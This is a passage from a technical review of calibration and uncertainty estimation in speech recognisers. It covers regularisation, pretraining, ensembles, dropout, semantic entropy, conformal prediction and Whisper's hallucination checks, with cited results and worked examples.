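Regularisation covers techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. In their 2020 study, Li and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder on 100 hours of audiobooks with five such techniques, then trained it again five times, leaving out one technique each time. They measured the softmax confidence of tokens on easier and harder audiobooks:

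| Technique left out | Easier: WER | Easier: area | Easier: NCE | Harder: WER | Harder: area | Harder: NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.976 | −0.195 | 21.6% | 0.912 | 0.131 |
| Dropout | 7.8% | 0.977 | −0.204 | 22.0% | 0.916 | 0.130 |
| Parameter averaging | 8.2% | 0.974 | −0.189 | 24.8% | 0.903 | 0.120 |
| Label smoothing | 10.6% | 0.985 | 0.106 | 24.6% | 0.950 | −0.131 |
| Weight noise | 12.9% | 0.978 | −0.459 | 25.8% | 0.925 | −0.012 |
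| Masking | 10.8% | 0.952 | 0.012 | 34.3% | 0.911 | 0.160 |

"Area" means the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correct tokens, and NCE is normalised cross-entropy. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and weight noise adds small random changes to the parameters.

Every technique lowered the word error rate, but label smoothing had opposite effects on NCE in the two test sets, probably because it made the scores too low on easy speech. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.2, which sets a target of about 0.80. If every token scored 0.80 and 94% were correct, NCE would be about −0.35. On the harder audiobooks, where more tokens were wrong, lower scores were closer to the actual accuracy.

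Label smoothing also made it harder to tell right tokens from wrong ones. On the harder audiobooks, the area under the curve was 0.950 without smoothing and 0.912 with it. The true effect on ranking is probably larger, because the recogniser without smoothing made more errors, and more errors make a high area harder to reach.

Some confident errors remained despite label smoothing. When Li and colleagues kept only utterances above a very high confidence threshold, the word error rate rose sharply instead of falling. A developer who uses label smoothing for accuracy will therefore probably need to correct the confidence scores separately.

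The study reports one recogniser for each combination, so some differences may be due to chance. The recognisers also produced different transcripts, which makes their NCE values hard to compare.

### Adding noise, masks and accents to the training data

Training on noisy recordings can teach a recogniser when to lower its scores, which smoothing cannot do. If a ventilator drowns out the end of "fifteen" in some recordings and of "fifty" in others, the same sound is labelled as both words. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the recogniser divides the probability between them according to how often each occurs with that sound. This works only if the training data contains enough examples of that kind of noise.

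Whisper is well calibrated in moderate noise, which fits this account. Its large and varied training set is probably part of the reason, but Huo and colleagues did not test this.

Training on the same kind of speech as the test data does not guarantee calibrated scores either. Jia and Van hamme fine-tuned their recogniser on the training part of CHiME-6, the collection of dinner party conversations, but its softmax token scores still had an ECE of 13.63% on the test part. They report no ECE from before the fine-tuning, so it may have improved calibration.

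Masking the spectrogram, a picture of sound energy by time and frequency, also makes training harder but takes fewer resources. Li and colleagues hid short stretches of time and two groups of up to 27 of the 80 frequency bands in each recording. Masking reduced the WER on harder audiobooks from 34.3% to 21.6%, but the area barely rose, from 0.911 to 0.912. The increase in correct tokens should have raised the area by itself, so the ranking probably got worse.

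One possible reason is that the reference transcript still includes words that the masks have hidden in the audio. Training then rewards the recogniser for guessing those words from context, which might encourage confident guesses in noise. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Accented speech added to the training data has to match the speech the recogniser will be used on. *PAREDA* (2026) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on GLOBE, another collection of accented English, and then on accented discussions of language-processing research. The first step raised the WER on the discussions for every size, from 13.46% to 15.84% for the medium model. The second step cut the medium model's WER to 4.53%. Some of that gain may come from learning the topic and recording conditions rather than the accents.

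Training on a single accent can also give worse results for that accent than training on several. The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 11.9% on Indian speakers after training on all the accents in the discussions, and 12.6% after training only on Indian speakers.

Fine-tuning on regional speech need not make a recogniser much worse on familiar speech. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on two collections of British public-service speech. Each fine-tuned version did best on the collection it was trained on and was better than the original model on the other collection. The original had the lowest WER on a baseline dataset, at 3.6%, but the fine-tuned versions were close.

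Developers can also add recordings without speech to the training data. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) fine-tuned only three of the decoder's attention heads, the parts that select information from other positions, on such recordings. Whisper then invented text for 15.5% of a set of urban sounds, and the number of inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. The WER on audiobooks rose by only 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning the whole decoder on the same kind of data raised the WER to 100%.

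### Pretraining on unlabelled audio

Transcribing speech from a new setting is expensive, but a team may have plenty of untranscribed recordings to use for pretraining, in which the encoder learns patterns in sound without transcripts. Li and colleagues tested this in their 2021 study. They pretrained an encoder on 57,700 hours of audiobooks using wav2vec 2.0, which learns to identify hidden stretches of audio from the audio around them. They then continued pretraining on a mixture that included talks from TED-LIUM or phone calls from Switchboard, and fine-tuned the recogniser on the same 100 transcribed hours of audiobooks as before.

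The accuracy results are close to what a team would want. The WER on audiobooks stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It fell from 9.4% to 8.4% on TED-LIUM (a relative reduction of 10.6%) and from 28.3% to 24.2% on Switchboard (14.5%).

The effect on confidence is less clear. The table compares confidence models trained on audiobooks for the recognisers without and with the extra pretraining:

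| Scores | Area before | Area after | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM words | 98.78% | 98.87% | 18.28% | 17.55% |
| TED-LIUM utterances | 71.24% | 74.00% | 23.17% | 22.48% |
| Switchboard words | 96.45% | 96.80% | 18.59% | 19.00% |
| Switchboard utterances | 52.31% | 58.54% | 28.35% | 25.59% |

The areas all rose, but part of the rise was automatic because the recogniser got more words right. The equal error rate, which does not have this problem, got worse for Switchboard words. When the confidence models were also trained on the new domain, pretraining made the equal error rate worse in three of the four cases.

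Li and colleagues give no calibration figures for the recogniser with the extra pretraining. It may have become better calibrated, or its confidence may have risen along with its accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues found that image classifiers built on large pretrained models were much better calibrated on unfamiliar data, and that pretraining explained this better than model size did.

Other methods adapt the recogniser to unlabelled audio during use, often guided by its own confidence, which is risky when confident words are wrong. Fang and colleagues compared methods on the 100 noisy recordings on which the smallest Whisper model was most confident. A method that relied on the model's uncertainty had a WER of 63.00%, while their own method, which used other models to judge the transcripts, had a WER of 45.17%. They did not show that the adapted recogniser's confidence was calibrated.

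### Accuracy and calibration are rarely reported together

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both a retrained recogniser's WER on familiar speech and its calibration on unfamiliar speech. In *DeCRED*, Polok, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025) added a second output layer partway through the decoder and trained it to predict the same tokens. Average WER fell from 6.4% to 6.3% on seven familiar test sets and from 18.2% to 16.2% on four unfamiliar ones, but they did not report calibration.

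*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) trained a recogniser for whispered speech with a method that takes uncertainty into account. The recogniser's character error rate was 0.63% on normal speech and 1.31% on whispered Mandarin, where the best earlier system had 1.58%. These figures show that special training need not harm recognition of familiar speech, but they don't measure whether the confidence scores are right.

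### Why training cannot guarantee calibration

Better experiments could show which methods usually work, but they could not produce one that works on all unfamiliar speech, because unlabelled audio does not determine which words were spoken.

Suppose someone asks "Can you pass me the …?", pronouncing the last word with a vowel between those of "pen" and "pin", and a recogniser transcribes it as "pin". Speakers who pronounce the word this way mean "pin" 95% of the time in one town and 20% of the time in another. The recordings from the two towns sound exactly the same, and the developer has no transcripts from either.

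Any training method that uses only this audio and the same older data will produce the same recogniser for both towns. The correct scores for "pin", 0.95 and 0.20, differ by 0.75, so any single score is wrong by at least 0.375 in at least one town. More unlabelled recordings don't help, because they also sound the same in both towns.

A recogniser could avoid the problem by choosing among K possible tokens at random and giving each choice a score of 1/K. If one of the tokens is correct, these scores are calibrated everywhere, but the transcripts are useless. The limit therefore applies to recognisers designed to find the right words.

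A guarantee is possible under extra assumptions. The simplest is that the team has a random sample of transcribed speech from enough speakers in the new setting. The team can then measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and correct it, within a known margin of error.

A team without transcripts of its new recordings can reweight its old transcribed data to match the new mix of recordings. This assumes that only the mix has changed, so the same audio still corresponds to the same words with the same probabilities. It also requires every kind of new recording to occur in the old data.

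Suppose 90% of the words scored 0.90 in the old data come from a quiet office and 10% from beside a ventilator. The recogniser gets 93% of the office words right and 60% of the ventilator words. Overall accuracy is 89.7%, so the score looks calibrated. If half of the words scored 0.90 in a new clinic come from beside a ventilator, the team gives the office words a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 and the ventilator words a weight of 0.5 / 0.1. The expected accuracy is then 76.5%.

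This assumption is more plausible for noise than for accents, because an accent changes which word a vowel stands for. The rest of the recording may reveal the accent, but this helps only if the old data contain transcribed speech in that accent.

The team can instead assume that each word still sounds the same and only its frequency has changed. If "fifty" was nine times as common as "fifteen" in the old data and the two are equally common in the new clinic, the team can divide the recogniser's odds for "fifty" by nine, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.50. If the recogniser distinguishes the words well enough, the team can estimate the new frequencies from its output and its known error rates.

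Unlabelled audio can show that the mix of sounds has changed, but confirming that the sounds still mean the same words requires transcripts or other outside evidence.

### An acceptance test for a retrained recogniser

Because no method is safe for all speech, a team needs a rule for deciding whether a retrained recogniser is good enough for its own use. Before training, the team should set the largest increase in WER it will accept on familiar speech, such as 0.2 percentage points. If it sets the limit after seeing the results, it can always choose one that the new recogniser meets.

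Both recognisers should transcribe the same recordings, and the team should resample speakers to get a 95% interval for the difference in WER. The new recogniser passes only if the whole interval is below 0.2. An observed rise of 0.1 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 would not show whether accuracy was harmed, because the true change could be a fall of 0.1 or a rise of 0.3. If the observed rise stayed at 0.1, the team would need more than four times as many speakers to bring the upper end below 0.2.

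A difference that is not statistically significant therefore does not rule out harm. In Polok and colleagues' tests, the WER on Switchboard rose from 9.2% to 9.4% (p = 0.19), and the true rise could be more than 0.2 percentage points.

The team should test confidence on noise types and accents that it did not use for training, fitting a correction or choosing between models. It should report the signed gap, ECE, accuracy and deletion rate for each condition. It should also report calibration on familiar speech, where the scores may now be too low.

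Fitting a temperature to the old recogniser takes less work than retraining, so the team should also check whether retraining gives better calibration. They should fit a temperature to each recogniser, using the same held-out recordings, and compare the two on the unfamiliar speech. If the old recogniser with a temperature is just as well calibrated, retraining is not worth doing to reduce overconfidence, though it may still be worthwhile for accuracy.

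If a new method changes the loss, it should be compared with ordinary training on the same data, repeated several times. *The Matching Principle* (2026) reports that Whisper had a word error rate of 14.63% when trained with a penalty designed for a simulated accent change, compared with 23.26% for the baseline. But a rerun with ordinary cross-entropy and no penalty reached 13.91%. With only the baseline for comparison, the penalty would have seemed responsible for an improvement that ordinary training could also achieve.

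## Comparing several models or several outputs

Training the same recogniser several times from different random starting points produces several recognisers with similar accuracy. They tend to agree on speech that resembles the training data, because they were all trained to give the same answers on it. Nothing in training makes them agree on other speech, so disagreement can be a sign that a recording is unfamiliar.

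Researchers call a group of models used together an ensemble, and usually average its members' probabilities. Suppose five recognisers process a word with an unfamiliar vowel. Three give "pin" a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.10. The ensemble's confidence in "pin" is the average, 0.61, which is much lower than the 0.95 from each of the first three models alone.

### Uncertainty in the audio and in the model

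An average score of 0.5 across several models can arise in two ways. A ventilator may have drowned out the end of the word, so that any good recogniser would divide its score between "fifteen" and "fifty". Or the sound may be clear but unlike the training data, so that different models give high scores to different words. More training data can resolve the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first, because the microphone did not pick up the end of the word.

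With M models, the usual way to separate the two is:

model uncertainty = H((1/M) × Σ_m p_m) − (1/M) × Σ_m H(p_m), where H is ordinary entropy

The left-hand term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. The term subtracted from it is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which estimates the uncertainty in the audio. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, two models choosing between "fifteen" and "fifty" might give:

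| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty in the audio | Uncertainty in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

An editor deciding whether to check a word can use total uncertainty, since the word can be wrong because noise drowned it out or because the model doesn't know the accent. A developer choosing recordings for annotators to transcribe should look at model uncertainty, because a human may not be able to hear a drowned-out word either.

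Comparing only the words that two models write doesn't show whether the models disagree substantially or are both unsure. If one model gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.52 and the other gives it 0.48, they write different words, although the model uncertainty, which measures how much their probabilities differ, is below 0.001.

### Comparing whole transcripts

The formula is easy to apply to an image classifier, which chooses one label from a short list. Whisper's vocabulary allows about 10^47 different ten-token transcripts, far too many to sum over. The models' steps may also stop corresponding. If one model has written "ice" and another "I", their next predictions continue different text.

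Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, solve this by giving every model the same preceding tokens. The ensemble first produces a few candidate transcripts with beam search. At each step of a candidate, all the models predict the next token from the same audio and text, and the formula compares their predictions. The method then averages the results over the steps and candidates, giving more weight to more probable candidates.

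Averaging over tokens can hide a single doubtful word. If two models disagree on a dose by 0.368 nats and agree on the other 29 tokens, the average model uncertainty for the transcript is only 0.012 nats. The score for each token is therefore better for finding errors, while the score for the whole transcript is better for detecting unfamiliar recordings.

Malinin and Gales trained an ensemble of speech recognition models on audiobooks. They tested whether its uncertainty measures could reveal recognition errors and distinguish familiar audiobooks from harder audiobooks, recorded meetings and French speech. The measures helped with both tasks, and combining the models also lowered the word error rate. Total uncertainty worked better than model uncertainty for finding errors. The meetings and French speech were easier to detect than the harder audiobooks, which differ much less from the training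 data.

Isolating model uncertainty was especially useful in the machine translation tests, probably because a sentence has many good translations, so a translation model is often uncertain even about familiar text. Transcription involves less of this harmless uncertainty. Both speech tasks measure discrimination, not calibration.

### What ensembles did for calibration outside speech

The best-known evidence on calibration comes from outside speech recognition. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers of images, text, online advertising data and bacterial DNA on data increasingly different from their training data. For two image collections, it measured ECE under 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives the median ECE and the upper quartile, which represents the harder conditions. Dropout here means averaging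 the outputs of many runs of one network, with different units switched off at random in each run.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

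Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, fell behind the ensemble in calibration as distortion increased. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

Ensembles did not always have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile of ECE was 3.1% for the ensemble and 2.2% for temperature scaling, so the simpler method was better in the easiest conditions. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%, no better than the single network's 9.7%. In the DNA test, which included bacteria the classifiers had never seen, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9.

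Later work on images supports the main result. Roschewitz and colleagues studied 420 classifiers, including some trained with special loss functions, and found that ensembling was still one of the most effective ways to keep calibration from deteriorating on unfamiliar data. Ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models performed best, and rescaling each network's outputs before averaging them worked better than rescaling the average. No comparable study of speech recognisers appears to exist.

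Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident on familiar speech, even when each recogniser was calibrated alone. It lowers the highest scores wherever the models differ, while the combined transcript is often more accurate than any one model's.

### Using dropout to select recordings

Training several recognisers is expensive, so developers can use dropout in a single recogniser instead. They normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the recogniser can produce a different transcript each time it processes the same recording, and the variation between transcripts serves as a measure of uncertainty.

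*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training* (2020) compares several outputs from one recogniser to choose which machine-made transcripts are safe to train on. In this method, called DUST, a recogniser trained on labelled speech transcribes each unlabelled recording once without dropout and several times with it. If the dropout transcripts are close enough to the one made without dropout, the recording and that transcript join the training data for a new recogniser, which can then repeat the process. A strict team might, for example, reject a ten-word transcript if any dropout version differed from it by more than one word.

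The filter is based on the assumption that transcripts which stay the same are usually right. *On Unsupervised Uncertainty-Driven Speech Pseudo-Label Filtering and Model Calibration* (2022), a follow-up to DUST, reports that filtering may fail when the new speech differs greatly from the labelled speech, and that it tended to succeed when the recogniser was well calibrated. It may therefore work poorly for a team that turns to dropout because its recogniser is overconfident on a new accent. Such a team should compare a sample of the accepted transcripts with what the speakers said before relying on the filter.

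Dropout can also help a team decide which recordings to send to human annotators, in which case the team looks for high variation instead of low. *Advancing African-Accented Speech Recognition* (2023) does this with AfriSpeech-200, the corpus of African-accented English. Its combined clinical and general experiment starts with 17,400 of the 58,000 training recordings. The method runs a fine-tuned recogniser several times with dropout on the remaining recordings and uses word error rates to measure how uncertain its output is. It then selects the most uncertain recordings, 6,500 in the combined experiment.

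Choosing only uncertain recordings for annotation could miss the errors that matter most for calibration. If a recogniser writes "pin" for a New Zealander's "pen" in every run, the recording looks easy and isn't chosen. Adding some random recordings from each accent would give annotators a chance to find such errors.

### Disagreement compared with Whisper's own scores

Bondarenko and colleagues tested whether disagreement between outputs is a better sign of errors than a recogniser's own probabilities. They compared Whisper's transcript with the output of wav2vec 2.0, which their system already used to divide long recordings into segments. They also compared the original transcript with Whisper's transcript of the same audio stretched by 33%, which also changed the pitch of the voice.

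A program aligned each pair of transcripts and marked the differences. There were usually too many, so the researchers tried filters. One discarded differences where one transcript used English letters and the other used Russian, since these were probably the same word written two ways. Another kept a difference only if a language model scored the alternative higher than Whisper's version.

None of these methods reliably caught more errors than Whisper's own scores for the same number of flagged words. Flagging a word when either Whisper's score or the disagreement was suspicious did not reliably help. The test used seven Russian lecture recordings, and Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent winner to its small size. The recordings came from fairly quiet halls, whereas disagreement should be most useful on unfamiliar speech. The result doesn't rule out an advantage in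 heavy noise or with new accents, but a team should not assume there is one.

Flagging the words on which two recognisers disagree causes many false alarms if the second recogniser is weaker. Suppose the main recogniser gets 50 of 1,000 words wrong and the second gets 150 wrong. In 20 places they output the same wrong word, and in another ten they output different wrong words. Disagreement then catches 30 of the main recogniser's 50 errors but also flags 120 correct words, so only a fifth of the flagged words are wrong.

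Disagreement, unlike a low score, provides another candidate for the doubtful word. In preliminary experiments, Bondarenko and colleagues found that asking a large language model to choose between the two versions may reduce the word error rate. However, the language model would choose by context, which could favour "fifty" over a correctly heard "fifteen".

### Sampling answers from speech language models

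A recogniser built on a language model can produce different outputs for the same audio if it chooses tokens at random, according to their probabilities, on each of several runs. This requires neither dropout nor a second model. If the outputs agree, the model is presumably more certain.

Outputs can differ in wording but agree in meaning. Suppose ten samples contain "fifteen milligrams" four times, "15 mg" three times and "fifty milligrams" three times. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 1.09 nats, while grouping the two that mean the same gives 0.61. The second figure, called semantic entropy, addresses the same problem that arises when a word's probability is split among several spellings.

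A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether the audio supports it. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared these methods on three language models that accept audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. For each question, they had the model give one main answer with little randomness, then drew ten additional random answers and used another language model to group those with the same meaning. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones, as a range over the three models (chance is 0.50).

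| Test | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Average uncertainty per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (general audio) | 0.82–0.84 | 0.72–0.82 | 0.66–0.73 |
| MMAR (audio reasoning) | 0.67–0.70 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.58–0.62 |
| MMSU (spoken language) | 0.74–0.80 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.64–0.69 |
| SAKURA (multi-step reasoning) | 0.71–0.77 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| AQUA-Bench (unanswerable questions) | 0.71–0.83 | 0.52–0.89 | 0.62–0.81 |
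| Audio-Hallucination (sounds that are absent) | 0.75–0.78 | 0.44–0.71 | 0.69–0.78 |

On the four general tests, semantic entropy beat the token-based score for every model. The last two tests gave less consistent results. P(True) was the best method for Audio Flamingo 3 on unanswerable questions, at 0.89, but it scored 0.44, worse than chance, for the same model on absent sounds. Asking a model to check its own answer can fail because the expectations that led to the mistake can also lead the model to rate the answer as correct.

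Kuan and colleagues did not test transcription, so their study bears on it only indirectly. They mainly tested questions with a limited set of possible answers, and they measured ranking rather than calibration. Their closest results to transcription are for MMSU questions about perceiving speech, where semantic entropy scored 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 on the reasoning questions in the same test.

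Grouping whole transcripts by meaning would also work poorly for long recordings. Ten samples of a 100-word passage could all differ somewhere in meaning, which would give the highest possible entropy without showing which words were doubtful. A team would need to align the samples, compare them word by word or phrase by phrase, and decide which differences matter. For example, "cannot" and "can't" are equivalent in a medical note but perhaps not in a verbatim court record.

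### Errors that all the models share

Agreement between models is evidence of correctness only if they tend to make different mistakes. Five recognisers trained on the same American speech may all have learned to hear a certain vowel as the one in "pin". If each gives "pin" a probability of 0.95 when a New Zealander says "pen", the average is still 0.95 and model uncertainty is zero. Dropout is even less likely to expose the error, because every run uses the same learned parameters with a few units missing.

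No published experiment appears to measure how often different recognisers make the same confident errors on accented speech. Sayed and colleagues found less disagreement on accented recordings, which is consistent with shared errors, but those recordings were also much shorter. Malinin and Gales found a clearer shared failure in translation, where ensembles given text in the wrong language sometimes copied it with high confidence instead of translating it.

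Models trained on different speech should share fewer errors. Suppose the team adds a sixth recogniser, trained on New Zealand speech, that gives "pin" the correct probability of 0.20. Model uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.21 nats, which may be enough to flag the word. But the average score falls only to 0.83, because the other five recognisers give "pin" a much higher probability. If the team knows the speaker is from New Zealand, it would do better to use the sixth recogniser alone.

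### What the extra runs cost

An ensemble of five recognisers takes about five times the computing and storage of one. Five dropout runs need a similar amount of computing but only one stored model. A recogniser that processes 525 seconds of audio per second would slow to about 105 if it ran five times on the same hardware, though parallel runs can reduce the delay. Bondarenko and colleagues note that the stretched audio adds little overhead if the graphics processor has spare capacity, and that the wav2vec 2.0 transcript took no extra computing because their system needed that model anyway.

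Training an ensemble can take more computation than using it. Malinin and Gales report a training time of eight days on eight V100 graphics processors for speech, but don't state whether this covers one recogniser or the whole ensemble. If it covers one, ten recognisers would take 640 processor-days. Two or three of their speech models provided most of the benefit, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks were enough for most of the gain on images.

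Restricting dropout to the last layer takes much less computation, because the rest of the network runs only once. But in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this method's median ECE was 13.6%, slightly worse than the single network's 12.7%.

A team can also reserve the extra runs for doubtful recordings. Running one recogniser on everything and four more on the 10% with the lowest confidence takes 1.4 times the computing of a single recogniser, instead of five times. Kuan and colleagues tried a similar scheme, switching to a slower, step-by-step answer when uncertainty was high. It used 24% to 64% of the tokens needed to answer every question step by step, but it improved accuracy only where step-by-step answers were helpful. On MMAR, step-by-step answers were less accurate than direct answers for all three models, and the combined scheme was no more accurate than direct answers for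 any of them.

Selecting recordings by confidence also means that a confidently wrong "pin" never reaches the other recognisers. The team should therefore send them a random sample of high-scoring recordings too, and have people transcribe part of it to find errors that all the recognisers share.

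## Deciding which words and transcripts to accept

Editors rarely have time to check every word, so a team has to decide which words to accept unchecked. Suppose checking a word costs 1 and leaving an error in the transcript costs 10. Accepting a word that has probability p of being right costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, so checking is cheaper whenever p is below 0.90. In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of checking / cost of a missed error)

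If a wrong dose is 200 times as bad as having to check one, the confidence threshold for accepting a dose is 0.995. In a searchable podcast archive, where a missed error might be only twice as bad as a check, the threshold is 0.50.

The formula requires the true probability that a word is correct, but an overconfident recogniser's scores are too high. If noisy words scored 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one leads to an average loss of 2, twice the loss from checking it, but a threshold of 0.90 would still accept it. The formula also assumes that editors notice every error in the words they check. If they notice only 80%, a check prevents an average loss of 8 instead of 10 for each wrong word, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

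Some teams have a fixed amount of editing time instead. An editor who can check 5% of the words should check the 5% with the lowest confidence scores. The scores must discriminate well between correct and incorrect words, but they don't need to be calibrated. With calibrated scores, the team could also estimate how many errors remain in the other 95%.

The same reasoning works for whole transcripts. Thirty words with calibrated scores of 0.99 contain 0.3 errors on average, even if errors tend to occur together. At 10 per error, accepting them costs 3 on average. If listening to the whole recording costs 5, the team should accept the transcript, provided that the recogniser hasn't left out any words.

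### How errors increase with the share accepted

To compare thresholds, a team can plot the error rate among accepted words against the share of words accepted. The earlier example of 1,000 words gives three points on this curve. The last column uses the costs of 1 and 10:

| Lowest score accepted | Share accepted | Errors among accepted words | Errors in the last group added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
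| None | 0% | – | – | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 16.7% | 30% | 1,600 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 20% | 50% | 2,000 |

Accepting the words scored 0.95 saves nothing here, because only 90% of them are correct, which is exactly the break-even point. The table also shows why a team should not choose a threshold by the average error rate alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises the average error rate only from 10% to 16.7%, but 30% of the newly accepted words are wrong.

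Each condition needs its own curve. Suppose words scored 0.85 are right 90% of the time in a quiet office, but beside a ventilator only words scored 0.98 are that accurate. The threshold should then be 0.85 in the office and 0.98 beside the ventilator. If no score beside the ventilator reaches 90% accuracy, the editor should check everything recorded there. When a team cannot tell which condition applies, as often happens with accents, it can use the strictest threshold for everyone, though this means more checking.

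### What conformal prediction guarantees

A threshold chosen from labelled recordings may work less well on new ones. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. The user chooses an error probability, and if it is 10%, the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). Conformal prediction works with any prediction method.

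Suppose a team has 99 recordings with correct transcripts. It gives each correct transcript a strangeness score, which is higher when the recogniser assigns that transcript a lower probability. It then sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th lowest as the cutoff. For a new recording, the set contains every possible transcript with a strangeness score at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee requires the old and new recordings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 recordings is equally likely. The new recording's correct transcript is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated, but poor scores make the sets larger.

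New noise invalidates the coverage guarantee. If the calibration recordings come from a quiet office, about 10% of correct transcripts there fall outside the cutoff. Beside a ventilator, 40% might, so the sets would contain the right transcript only 60% of the time, with no visible warning. A new accent can have the same effect. A new speaker can also be a problem if the 99 calibration recordings come from only ten people.

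The guarantee is also an average over all recordings. If 5% of recordings have a particular accent, the sets for that accent could always miss the right transcript while the sets for all other recordings contain it 95% of the time, and the overall figure would still be about 90%. Calibrating separately for each accent fixes this if the team has enough labelled speech for each one and knows which accent each recording has.

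*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports 90% coverage after a change in the inputs, but on synthetic data with five classes, not speech. Any such method still needs transcripts or further assumptions when the same sound stands for different words in two places.

### Conformal prediction on speech

Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*, tested the approach on 2,620 clean audiobook recordings with wav2vec 2.0. They aimed for sets of transcripts with an 80% chance of including at least one with a WER below 2%. About 82% of the sets included one, but the sets contained 29 to 44 transcripts on average.

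These recordings average about 20 words, and any transcript of fewer than 50 words must be perfect to have a WER below 2%. The guarantee therefore amounts to an 80% chance that one of roughly 30 transcripts is right, with no indication of which one. Ernez and colleagues could not have guaranteed a chance much above 80%, because the recogniser produced no good enough candidate for 15% to 17% of the recordings.

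They also applied the method to single words, using a classifier based on how often each word appeared in the recogniser's other candidates. For each word, the output was "right", "wrong" or, when uncertain, both. With a target of 90%, the output included the true label for about 90% of words overall, but for only about half of the wrong words. Only about 6% of the words were wrong, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

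Calibrating separately for right and wrong words raised coverage to 90% for both, but the method then marked about 55% of words as uncertain. An editor would have to check more than half of a transcript that was already 94% correct. Ernez and colleagues did not test noise or unfamiliar accents, where the coverage guarantee might not hold.

A related method suits teams that only want an acceptance threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes testing candidate thresholds with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If a threshold accepts 600 independent recordings and 18 of their transcripts contain an error, the observed error rate is 3%, but Hoeffding's bound only puts the true rate below 8% with 95% confidence. A team that can tolerate 5% would need to choose a stricter threshold or label more recordings. This method also assumes that future recordings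 resemble the labelled ones.

### Missing words and invented text

Word scores cannot reveal words that the recogniser left out, but a team can look for omissions by comparing the length of the transcript with the amount of speech in the recording. If people in a clinic usually say about 50 words in 20 seconds, a 15-word transcript of 20 seconds of speech needs checking, however high its scores.

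Recognisers can also write fluent text when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known evidence of harm comes from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, summarised in Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). They ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a speech collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or invented associations between people. Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

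In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of Whisper on 301,317 files without speech, and it wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. About 35% of these outputs were just "thank you" or "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper's training data included video subtitles. Other recognizers also write text when there is no speech. In tests reported in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.

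### Whisper's own checks

OpenAI's Whisper software checks each stretch of up to 30 seconds in three ways:

| Check | What it measures | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | The recogniser's average confidence in its tokens | Below −1 is suspect |
| Compression ratio | The size of the text divided by its size after compression | Above 2.4 is suspect |
| No-speech probability | Whisper's estimate that the stretch contains no speech | Above 0.6 suggests silence |

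An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio can indicate that Whisper has repeated a phrase many times. If either check fails, Whisper tries again, choosing tokens more randomly.

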